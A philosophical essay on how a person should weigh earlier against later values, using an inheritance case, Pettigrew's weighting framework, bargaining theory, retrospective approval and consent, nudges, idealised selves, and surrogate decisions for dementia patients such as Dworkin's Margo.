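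The debate is especially pressing for people who think a good life consists in getting what you want. H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling an unconditional past desire, such as the young Parfit's, adds to a person's well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk, argues that those who explain well-being by fulfilled desires have to reject this view. Preference utilitarians, who want everyone's preferences satisfied as far as possible, have a similar difficulty. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen sets out three general positions they could take on past preferences and finds that each creates new problems.

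In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. He argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it matter. On this view, if she would rate marriage at 4 while married and single life at 2 while single, she should marry, even if she would rate single life at 6 while married.

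*Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno, 2025) explains a later version of Bykvist's view with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man loves adventure and dreads a quiet life, but in old age he prefers quiet and disapproves of his adventures. He gets an adventurous youth and a quiet old age.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| **Young self's attitude** | 10 | −5 |
| **Old self's attitude** | −3 | 7 |

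Bykvist counts the 10 towards the man's well-being in youth and the 7 towards his well-being in old age. He leaves out the other two numbers, which represent the young man's dread of old age and the old man's disapproval of his youth. Since he excludes both, his view isn't prejudiced against the past. On this view, Mara's earlier wish about how to spend the money doesn't affect how well off she is at any time, because she spends it after the wish has gone. Bykvist allows that such wishes may matter to the value of her life as a whole.

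His argument relies on cases like a woman who rates her youth at −2 and her old age at −4 when she is young, but rates them at 2 and 4 when she is old. Adding the two ratings of each period gives 0 for both, yet her life has surely improved. Moreno answers that we should distinguish how good a period is for her from how well off she is during it. Both periods may be equally good for her, but when young she dislikes both, for a total of −6, and when old she likes both, for a total of 6.

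Moreno also thinks Bykvist's view seems right only because we confuse two kinds of attitude. A young man who loves grapes, but knows he will dislike them in old age, would enjoy some now and doesn't mind whether his older self eats any. But if he cares now about what his older self will own, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that just because it concerns a later time. The earlier Mara's love of wilderness was of this second kind. She wanted the forests to survive whether or not she would still care about them, so Bykvist's approach leaves out what she wanted.

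In *Prudence and past selves*, Dale Dorsey (2018) makes a similar argument about benefits to past selves, starting from the platitude that it is prudent to give up a small benefit now for a larger one later. It is much less clear what prudence requires towards the past. Dorsey argues that we can benefit our past selves in at least two ways and that traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate this. He has also argued, roughly, that if you expect your future self to cooperate with your present projects, you owe similar cooperation to your past self. This would give the later Mara a reason to fund forests only if she expects the same treatment from her own future selves. If she is content for a future self who loves opera to spend her money on it in old age, she can ignore her earlier self without inconsistency.

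Showing that a gift to forests would benefit the earlier Mara also doesn't establish that the later Mara should make it. The later Mara could agree that her old desire was real and that fulfilling it would be good for the person who had it, and still ask why she should be the one to pay for it.

### What earlier selves have earned

Pettigrew thinks a person may owe something to her earlier selves. He imagines Roshni, who is slightly inclined not to go to university. Her late grandmother wanted her to go, and had given up painting and country walks to teach her poetry and mathematics. If Roshni decided to go for that reason, nobody would think she had made a mistake. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician but two weeks ago came to care only about physics. Her earlier selves stayed in to study and practise while their friends went out. She has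 a place to study physics because of them, so when friends invite her to join a band, she may reasonably give some weight to what those selves wanted.

He goes further and argues that she must. Under his *Beneficiary Principle*, a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves has an obligation to give their preferences some weight. The larger the sacrifice, the more weight those preferences should get. The obligation is stronger if the later self sought the benefit, or could have given it up and didn't.

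Robert Nozick objected to similar principles about taxes and public goods, arguing that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that someone can have an obligation even if nobody may force her to meet it. He also imagines a group of captives who take turns making all the decisions. Each should consider what the others want when her turn comes, and a person's successive selves are in much the same position. This is a good reason to consider future selves, who have to live with the result, but a weaker reason to consider past selves, who have had their turn. The captives' obligation also comes from the power they hold over one another rather than from any sacrifice.

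The comparison with the grandmother is also imperfect, because she died still wanting Roshni to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up her own ambition. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, each self kept its values for as long as it existed. But someone who thinks of Blandine as one person can say, as Thoma does about debts to oneself, that the benefactor has changed her mind.

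Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice causes more trouble. To exclude favours done to put others in one's debt, he does not count an act as a sacrifice if the person expects something in return, or would get it if things went as she intended. Roshni's grandmother made an investment if she taught Roshni so that she would go to university, but a sacrifice if she taught her so that she could choose for herself. Similarly, Blandine's earlier selves earn weight for their preferences if they worked to give her a choice, but not if they worked to make her a musician. So the selves who were most devoted to music earn none, while the others earn weight for preferences they were ready to see her abandon.

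By this test, the earlier Mara earns very little of the 50. She had a claim to the inheritance and won a coin toss, and she sacrificed nothing for either. The young woman who kept her savings invested, trusting herself to give a larger sum to forests at fifty, also does poorly by this test. She gave up the chance to help forests immediately, but she expected her older self to help them more, so Pettigrew would have to call it an investment. Yet she seems to have a stronger claim than Blandine's earlier selves do. If she has one, it comes from her trust and how her older self benefited from it, not from a sacrifice in Pettigrew's sense.

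Cases where following new values looks like a betrayal may not give us a simpler argument for giving weight to old values. Brandt discusses a case he credits to Parfit and James Griffin, which Pettigrew fills in. Bill, a proud atheist all his life, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel he should not send for one. Pettigrew agrees but doesn't think Bill's past values are the reason. He thinks Bill still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them, like a dieter offered a box of chocolates. Brenda, by contrast, converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Most people would let her have a priest. This difference suggests that we often defend old values because we suspect the person still holds them.

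### Open weights and unstable answers

Even if Mara owes her earlier self something, Pettigrew does not say how much. In a short summary of his view, he writes that these obligations leave "a lot of wiggle room". In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that the theory therefore gives little practical guidance. Fernando, for example, wants to bind himself to give pension money to charity, but in the version Burri discusses, he expects that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula supports either choice, depending on the weights.

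Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours charity for Fernando. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning she should choose the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Pettigrew could add moral quality to the list of considerations, but as the list grows, the decision depends more on the considerations and less on the formula. Burri thinks the formula is still useful for checking a decision reached in some other way, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

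In another review, Strohmaier (2021) would have liked more about higher-order utilities, meaning how much a person values having one set of values or another. These could help set the weights. If the earlier Mara hoped that honest reflection would change her, she has less cause to complain about a low weight on her values than if she dreaded the change.

Pettigrew himself admits that his formula can give different answers to the same question when someone describes the possibilities in more detail. He illustrates the problem with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura would rate a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure it is a biography. Going is therefore worth

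0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

to her. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure it is a drama, so going is worth 1 to her too. If we average their utilities for "seeing *Washington*", they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, both come to (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, and they should stay at home.

The same thing can happen within one life when a person's beliefs and values will change together. Pettigrew gives the example of adopting a girl called Sophie, when the parent's tastes will change as he learns whether she is an introvert. Adopting scores 2 if the possibilities are described coarsely and 0 if they are described more finely, while not adopting scores 1 either way. He proposes describing the possibilities in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, since further detail then makes no difference. This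 removes the inconsistency in principle, but a person would have to list the concerns of selves she might never become, and people are poor at foreseeing even the changes that do happen to them.

The weights can also make her reverse her plans. If each self gives itself a weight of 0.8, the earlier Mara will plan to give about 47 of the 50 to wilderness, but the later Mara will give wilderness only about 3. Someone who knew this could sell the earlier Mara a change of plan and then sell the later one a change back. Pettigrew accepts that people who favour their nearest selves can be exploited in this way but denies that this makes them irrational. That is a reasonable defence of each self, but sharing still doesn't give Mara a single standpoint to judge from both before and after her values change.

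### Bargaining instead of averaging

Bargaining theory offers a way to divide the money without comparing the two selves' utilities. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is the difference between what it gets from the agreement and what it would get if talks failed. If neither cause would receive anything without an agreement, Mara's two selves should maximise

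√w × √(50 − w),

which gives 25 to each. Doubling the medicine utility doubles every product and leaves the best division where it was.

The division depends heavily on what happens if the two selves don't agree. Mara actually has the money, so without an agreement her later self can spend all 50 on medicine, for a utility of 7.07. No division would give her later self more, so wilderness gets nothing. In an intermediate case, the earlier Mara has signed a pledge to wilderness that a court would enforce with a probability of 20 per cent. Without an agreement, the earlier self could then expect a utility of 0.2 × 7.07 = 1.41 and the later self 0.8 × 7.07 = 5.66. The Nash solution in this case gives wilderness about 9 of the 50.

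Bargaining theory therefore replaces a question about weights and scales with one about power. If we use it to predict what two negotiators would agree to, we should use the power they really have, and the earlier Mara has none. It gives an equal division only if we assume that neither self may simply take the money, which is the point in dispute. Someone who already thinks the selves have equal claims could still use Nash's method to work out a fair division, whatever scale is used to measure each self's gains.

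The two selves cannot literally negotiate, either. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. Each self keeps the bargain because breaking it would lead her to expect that she will break it again. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives examples of how such bargains can go wrong. In one, Dean wants to get a lot of work done and would do better if he went to bed early, but he stays up working because he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean will make good use of the rest. The essay suggests that a shared identity, such as thinking of oneself as a recovering alcoholic, can give successive selves enough trust to cooperate without calculating. But Dean's selves all want the same thing, while only one of Mara's two selves accepts the identity of "someone who protects forests". The other would lose nothing she values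 by breaking the pattern of cooperation.

### Arranging a mixture in advance

A person who expects her values to change can do better by arranging a compromise in advance than by letting her earlier and later selves compete over the outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues that if her values will become either A or B at random, it would be worth giving something up to make them become a suitably weighted mixture of the two.

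Suppose a younger Mara will have 50 to spend, and her values are equally likely to settle on wilderness or on medicine. If she lets that happen, each cause has an even chance of getting all the money, for an expected utility of 0.5 × √50 = 3.54. If she arranges to care about both equally, she will split the money and each cause will get 25, for a certain utility of √25 = 5. This is the same insurance that she and Leo could have given each other before the toss. Even a Mara who now cares only about wilderness would prefer caring about both to taking the gamble, though she would prefer keeping her present values to either. Here too, the insurance would have no benefit if each unit of money added as much utility as the one before.

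Someone replied to Christiano that future selves could probably reach most such trades without changing their values. The selves are so alike that each can treat her own choice as evidence of what the other would choose. If the Mara who loves medicine gives 25 to forests, she can expect that the Mara who loves wilderness would give 25 to hospitals. An evidential decision theorist might share for this reason.

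On this view, stopping the values from changing mainly adds transfers that benefit only one side. Suppose the Mara who came to love medicine could save a forest very cheaply, while the Mara who came to love wilderness could do nothing for hospitals. A mixture of their values would make the medicine-loving Mara help the other's cause and get nothing back. The same commenter thought this was fine, but said it depends on how the present self compares the utilities of her future selves, so the problem of scales arises again.

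Correlated choices work best when both selves exist, as they would if someone copied Mara and each copy developed differently. But the Mara who has come to love medicine knows that the Mara whose values went the other way never existed. Giving 25 to a forest won't bring 25 to any hospital, so the correlation gives her no reason to do it unless she cares about what would have happened had her values gone the other way. In the same discussion, Christiano accepted a similar limit on repaying an earlier self for its help. He thought this would work only for updateless agents or for those unsure whether their situation is real. He also doubted that an agent should particularly want to undo changes that have already happened. His argument gives the younger Mara a good reason to arrange a compromise before her values change, but if she didn't, it gives the later Mara no reason to act as though she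 had.

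## Approving of a deal after it has changed you

People who wonder whether they were right to marry, emigrate or sign a contract often ask whether they are glad of it now. If the deal has changed what they value, they judge it partly with values they got from it. The same would apply to Mara, even though asking this question seems to let her judge a deal without working out shares for her earlier and later values.

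*Reflective endorsement* is approval of a choice, or of one's own values, after thinking it over. It is more than pleasure at a good result. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think the gamble was wrong.

Suppose Leo's terms had required Mara to spend her half of the inheritance by running a forest reserve herself. She would have lived among the trees and kept loving wilderness. In fact she made no deal, nursed her dying father and came to care about medicine. Three versions of Mara could judge the deal. The earlier Mara would have wanted it. The Mara who made no deal thinks the reserve would have been a waste. The Mara who would have run the reserve would have defended it and been thankful that she never lost her love of forests.

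Mara judges a deal she never made by the values she acquired without it. The reserve keeper she would have become might have persuaded her otherwise, but that person never existed. If Mara had made the deal, she would be biased the other way, because she would judge it by the values she acquired while living under it.

### Glad either way, sorry either way

Suppose that each of the two later Maras would rate her own path at 8 and the other at 2.

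| | Rating of the deal | Rating of no deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara after making the deal** | 8 | 2 |
| **Mara after making no deal** | 2 | 8 |

Mara will approve of whatever she did, so her approval can't tell her which path was better. Approval is evidence for a deal only if it is more likely to follow a good deal than a bad one. Suppose you think a deal is equally likely to have been better or worse than no deal. If people come to approve of 90 per cent of the better deals they make and 30 per cent of the worse ones, your approval should raise your confidence that the deal was better to

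0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the deal changes people so thoroughly that 90 per cent approve of it whether it was better or worse, their approval should leave your confidence that it was better at 0.5.

The ratings can also be the other way round. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so high that the novel couldn't meet them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and wish she had written it.

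| | Rating of writing the novel | Rating of not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheragh after writing it** | 2 | 8 |
| **Cheragh after not writing it** | 8 | 2 |

If Cheragh doesn't write the book, she may sincerely wish she had signed a contract forcing her to finish it. If she had signed, she would have wished she hadn't. A rule against doing anything you will regret would forbid both options, so it can't help her choose. Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, has a similar problem, since he longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Howard suggests that Milo may have two bad options, in which case he has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether school is good for him.

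Approval of a deal is more informative when the person would have approved of it whether or not she had made it. If Mara would have rated the deal at 8 and no deal at 2 in either case, she could not dismiss her approval as a product of the deal. If she would approve only after making the deal, her approval would still show that she could live with the result, which matters to her even if it doesn't show that she chose well.

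We can't reliably break the tie in the first table by asking which path she would approve of more strongly after taking it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) gives a good counterexample. Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, so she should not have one. If she does, she will find the thought of that child's not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. She would approve more strongly of the wrong choice because she would love the child.

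### Harman's argument

Harman starts with a case in which the reasoning seems fine. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that if she works she will be glad of it tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood.

The same reasoning seems much less reliable in her other cases. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby now instead of waiting until she is older. If she has the baby, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. The parents of a deaf baby are considering a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child perceive sound. If they decline it, they expect to love the deaf adult their child becomes and not to wish for someone with a different character. In a third case, a person rather likes her laziness and her habit of challenging authority. She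 expects that joining the army reserves would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits.

To get from "I'll be glad" to "I should", you need a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible. Beliefs should always match the truth, which stays the same, so a better-informed future self is like an expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love, and that changes. Because the mother loves her child, she can reasonably prefer that the child exists, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer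 having one now.

Harman can therefore say that the mother's gladness is reasonable and that the mother still should have waited, without claiming that love has warped her judgement. Harman uses this point against an argument by some deaf adults, who are glad that nobody cured them as babies and conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies now. She thinks their gladness is reasonable because deafness has shaped who they are, but it has not yet shaped a baby.

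In the case of the paper, she will be glad she worked because working really is the better option. Harman concludes that expected gladness is usually good evidence about what to do, but that several things can defeat this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last of these applies to both of the later Maras. The reserve keeper can't imagine caring mainly about hospitals, and the Mara who cares about medicine can no longer identify with a life devoted to trees.

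### Comparing every path

Howard thinks Harman misidentifies the mistake. Suppose you have to choose between working on a paper and catching up with an old friend. You will be glad whichever you do, although neither will transform you or give you a new attachment. Howard thinks the mistake is to predict your attitude to one option and ignore the others. Your later gladness can support a choice if you would also have regretted the alternative and both attitudes would be reasonable. Howard applies this mainly to parents deciding for their children, and asks whether a decision is a permissible way to treat the child, not whether it is best.

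This is a good reply, because it lets parents take account of attitudes their decisions will help create. A child who hates piano lessons may grow up glad to have had them, and would have regretted never learning. If the child would be glad either way, the parents have to keep deliberating. Howard says this is true of cochlear implants, and rejects Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Harman denies that being glad either way makes both choices reasonable, since the fourteen-year-old would be glad either way but should still wait.

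Howard also discusses an old French clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and who later blessed his father for it. The son would presumably have been glad to have healthy legs too, so comparing the two paths seems to produce a tie. Howard breaks the tie by appealing to *adaptive preferences*, which the philosopher Jon Elster described as preferences people form unconsciously to fit the few options they have left. The father meant to narrow his son's options to clowning, so he couldn't tell whether his son's later gladness would be real approval or a way of coping. He had no such reason to doubt the gladness of a son with healthy legs.

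Harman leaves open whether it is always right to do what you would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. A case in Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) suggests that it isn't. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child.

| | Value of staying child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Before deciding** | 120 | 128 |
| **After adopting** | 8 | 12 |
| **After not adopting** | 120 | 128 |

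He would be glad if he adopted and sorry if he didn't, so he meets Howard's condition for adopting. But as a parent he would value his life little, and the alternative even less. Pettigrew thinks the man would do better to stay child-free and put up with a slight regret. This is convincing if the 12 and the 120 are on the same scale, which requires comparing values between selves, as Pettigrew's averaging method also does. Someone who rejects such comparisons can't object to the adoption in this way, but could hardly ignore a parent who said that nothing in life mattered much to him any more.

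### Consent after the event

People are especially tempted to rely on expected approval when they want to interfere with someone for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who criticised hypothetical contracts) described parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will later see them as wise. *A justification of paternalism* (Carter, 1974) develops a general theory of this kind, in which interference is justified only if the person consents before or afterwards, or would be disposed to consent after learning a relevant fact or correcting a logical error. Such consent is also enough to justify the interference, unless someone has obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or it depends on missing information or bad logic. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) also bases the justification on consent.

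Carter needs the exception for warping because of brainwashing. Without it, later consent would justify anything, even a scientist seizing people and making them approve of having been seized. Rawls raised the problem with the example of a psychiatric treatment that converts a patient to a new philosophical belief against her will. Howard explains that the psychiatrist's argument is circular. The psychiatrist says he may treat her because she will be glad, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

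Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that brainwashing is no special problem for consent given afterwards. If you brainwashed someone into agreeing to an operation next week, her consent would be worthless even though she gave it before the operation, because here too you would have bypassed her reasoning. Chwang adds that if a person already had an opinion, it surely counts for more than the one a brainwasher gave her. A child raised in a cult is a harder case, because she may never have had an earlier opinion to override. Yet ordinary parents also restrict their children and teach them the values by which they later approve of the restrictions. Chwang thinks we have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate causes of consent, but admits that he has not worked out how.

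Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly, since all values have causes, and Rawls's patient might come to hold values she could justify independently. Approval based on such values would be better than implanted approval. But the changed person's ability to give reasons is not enough, because people in cults can also give long and sincere justifications. We still need to know whether they could have recognised a good argument for leaving.

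Approving of an outcome also differs from consenting to what someone did. In an example Chwang discusses, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You are delighted to have missed the plane but can still demand compensation for the assault. Chwang therefore ties consent to not minding, in the sense of giving up your complaint, and leaves open whether you must also express that attitude. If a trustee had bound Mara to the reserve without asking her, she might love her life there and still object that the trustee had no right to choose it for her.

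Later consent may not always be necessary either. Suppose Enoch's stranger pulls you back from the unstable bridge and you condemn him for it afterwards. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the rescue was still not wrong if he didn't know you would object, but any further interference would be. This is plausible in an emergency, when the rescuer has to rely on a reasonable guess. It is a much weaker defence for someone who has time to ask, as Leo had before the toss.

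### When a nudge changes the judge

Governments can change people's choices without forcing them. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open, as when a library café puts healthy food at the top of its menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would later judge, with full information and no errors of reasoning, that it made them better off. Pettigrew points out that we should also ask whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of their choice, because some people would prefer to make their own mistakes.

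L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that this "as judged by themselves" test fails when a nudge changes the values of the person judging it. Pettigrew explains their objection with another adoption case. Someone without children values that life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 4. A government that nudges him into adopting will pass the test because he will be very glad of the nudge. But it has led him away from what he wanted and given him different wants. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes a more sinister version in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the new parent approves even when he learns everything it did.

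Asking for approval both before and after the nudge would block this one, since he did not want children at the time. It would allow the nudge in the earlier case, where parenthood makes everything seem less worthwhile. Pettigrew therefore keeps the two times but changes the question. Before the nudge and again afterwards, we ask which option is better according to a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times. If he gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter, the parent whose values fall would score

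¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the parent whose values rise, adopting scores

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38,

against 12, and the nudge is legitimate as long as he also gives his own present self the greater weight after adopting.

The second result is surprising because Pettigrew introduced that nudge as one that seemed plainly wrong. The nudge would fail his test only if the man gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. So a government that could make people love their new lives enough would nearly always pass. Pettigrew could say that such a large gain does count in favour of adopting, but it is more clearly a reason for the man to consider adoption than for officials to steer him towards it.

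Officials would also have to know the man's weights, and he may never have set any. If he hasn't, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that the man would have set weights that favoured it both before and afterwards. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' aims, which Pettigrew compares to putting party propaganda in schools. He doesn't think a violation of autonomy can explain what is wrong with this, if autonomy means endorsing one's values on reflection, because the new parent does endorse his values.

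The same worry applies to private deals. Suppose Leo had offered Mara poor terms and added the clause about the reserve because he knew life there would make her content with them. Her contentment would not justify the terms, even if it were sincere and lasting, because he had arranged it in advance.

### Which changes should count

These cases suggest that approval should count only if the change of values behind it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the person be informed. This excludes the approval of an explorer in one of Harman's examples, who will be glad of an expensive expedition only because misleading evidence will convince her that she has made a great discovery. It doesn't exclude the approval of the fourteen-year-old mother, who knows what she gave up. Information can also change values in ways that are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no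 falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, while the readers it converts think it helped them see the truth.

Freedom from coercion is a better condition for excluding cults, but people often come to value things through events they did not choose. Mara did not choose her father's illness, and children rarely choose their schools. Carlsmith considers asking instead whether the process would have worked with any content. If a speaker could have persuaded you of anything, your agreement with him is suspect. But you would also have become attached to a different home town if you had grown up there, and few people think this discredits their affection for their own. This condition therefore works better for convictions than for attachments. If Mara says that medicine matters more than forests for everyone,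 she should worry if any charismatic teacher could have convinced her of the opposite. She has less to worry about if she says only that she has come to care about the patients in one hospital.

Requiring advance approval would give the earlier self a veto. That is attractive when someone else wants to change you, and it would have stopped the campaign to make the child-free man adopt. As a general condition it is too strict, because people often can't appreciate a new way of life until they have lived it. Pettigrew observes that if autonomy required your earlier self to endorse your present values, many people would not be autonomous after becoming parents. But if endorsing your values at the time you have them were enough, an addict who endorses his craving would count as autonomous. Preferences about one's own preferences don't help much, since they tend to change too. The new parent,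 for example, is glad to be someone who puts a child first. Advance approval can also be too lenient, because the man who wanted children and then lost his enthusiasm for everything would have approved beforehand.

The most demanding condition is that the person reach her new values by reasoning her earlier self accepted. This is a natural requirement for changes of moral opinion. If Mara gave up forests because of an argument, and the earlier Mara already accepted that kind of argument, her earlier self has little reason to call the change a corruption. But hardly anyone comes to love a child or a landscape by argument. The condition also depends on the quality of the earlier reasoning. A woman who grew up in a cult may accept only the method of asking the leader, so she could never leave by a method she already accepted. Acceptable reasoning may also lead to several different values. The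 earlier Mara could have followed sound arguments to medicine or to animal welfare, depending on whom she happened to meet.

These conditions can give someone reason to doubt new values, but none can show that the new values are better than the old ones. A lie gives Mara a reason to recheck the facts, whereas coercion gives her a complaint against whoever coerced her. The lack of advance approval matters most when someone else, such as Leo or a government, wants to use her later approval to justify what they did to her. If her values changed through her own experience and nobody planned it, she has less reason to care that her earlier self would have objected.

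### Idealised selves who disagree

Someone who distrusts all three versions of Mara might appeal to a fourth, who knows everything relevant, imagines it vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On a popular view in metaethics, you should value whatever such an idealised version of you would value. If that version had definite views about the deal, Mara could defer to them without deciding which actual self to trust.

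Carlsmith was drawn to this view but came to doubt that it can do so much. A version of you with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one, and you might not be able to understand what it cared about. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

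There may also be many idealised versions of you, with different values. Suppose two copies of the earlier Mara set out to learn everything, and one begins in hospitals while the other begins in old forests. Both may learn all the facts and still disagree, because what each learned first affected how she responded to the rest. Each would approve of the route she had taken, which is the same pattern as in the first table, even though the judges are now better informed.

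Mara's present preferences about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, so she may not be able to rely on them to choose between the routes. To work out which route she would prefer if she were idealised, she would first have to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares this to holding that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. It isn't enough that a procedure would lead her to approve of it, because thorough enough brainwashing would too.

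He concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over you only if you choose to give it to them. Reflection is still useful on this view. Mara can still discover that river projects prevent no illness, or decide that she trusts what she would think after a calm year more than what she thinks today. Different idealised selves may also agree about many things. If nearly every informed Mara would reject the cult leader, whatever she had learned first, that is a good reason to distrust any approval the cult has produced. But the informed Maras may never agree about forests and hospitals, and she would then have to decide for herself how far to trust each of them.

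## Choosing for patients whose values have changed

Mara can think about her old and new values and decide how far to trust each. A patient with advanced dementia often can't, so a relative or doctor, called a surrogate, has to decide for her. Under *substituted judgement*, the surrogate tries to choose as the patient would if she were able to. An *advance directive* is a set of instructions the patient wrote beforehand, in which she may name a surrogate or describe the treatment she wants, such as no life support if she is ever in a permanent coma. Substituted judgement relies on a hypothetical decision, as Leo's claim to half the inheritance did, whereas a directive records an actual one.

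The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal order of priority. Doctors should follow a directive if there is one. If there isn't, the surrogate should use substituted judgement. The surrogate should do what would be good for the patient only if nobody knows what she valued or she has never been able to make such decisions. This order suits patients in a permanent coma, who have no present wants that could conflict with their earlier wishes, but people with dementia often do have such wants.

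For patients whose values have changed, substituted judgement is ambiguous in the same way as "the deal I wish I had made". The surrogate has to imagine the patient thinking clearly, and could give this imagined patient either the values she had before her illness or the ones she has now. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that the standard is tied to the values a patient held when she was last autonomous, which is the old-values reading. Lawyers and doctors have mostly adopted this reading as a convention, and philosophers disagree about whether it is right.

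### Margo

The disagreement centres on Margo, a 55-year-old woman with dementia whom Andrew Firlik met early in his medical training. She didn't know her carers' names and listened to the same songs again and again. But she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in *Losing persons*). In his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin, the critic of hypothetical contracts, asked readers to imagine that years earlier, with a clear mind, Margo had refused all treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

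Dworkin's argument favours letting Margo die. He distinguishes *experiential* interests in enjoying oneself and avoiding pain or boredom from *critical* interests in having what one values become a reality. A woman who loved dolls as a girl gains nothing if someone gives her a doll now, because her interest in dolls depended on enjoying them. But if a sailor cared about his wooden boat, Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but on Dworkin's view the critical interests she formed earlier are still hers, and they matter more to how well her life goes than her daily pleasures do. As *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains, it follows that even a carer who wants only what is best for Margo should judge by the values she used to hold.

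Dworkin also argues from autonomy. We let people smoke even though it harms them, and he thinks this is because autonomy protects a person's ability to live by her own character. Since Margo has lost that ability, respecting her autonomy means respecting what she decided while she had it. The argument wouldn't apply to someone who finds complicated medical choices too hard but still runs her daily life by her own convictions.

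Both arguments assume that the woman who refused treatment and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin holds that personal identity survives dementia. Someone who takes Parfit's view of identity might doubt that it survives in the sense that matters here. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think the earlier Margo could have authority even if she no longer exists, as long as her successor is no longer a person. They compare this authority to the say people have over what happens to their corpses. But the comparison leaves out the main reason for treating her, which is that, unlike a corpse, she can still enjoy songs.

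The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sides with the present Margo. Dresser sees no use in serving Margo's past interests, since a decision made today can affect only her present and future. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes Dresser as calling it "nonsense" to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

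Dworkin can reply that people can still serve a past interest, as they do when they preserve the dead sailor's boat. But preserving the boat takes nothing away from the sailor, whereas withholding antibiotics takes away everything Margo now enjoys. The example shows at most that her earlier interests count for something, and Dworkin still has to show that they outweigh her present ones.

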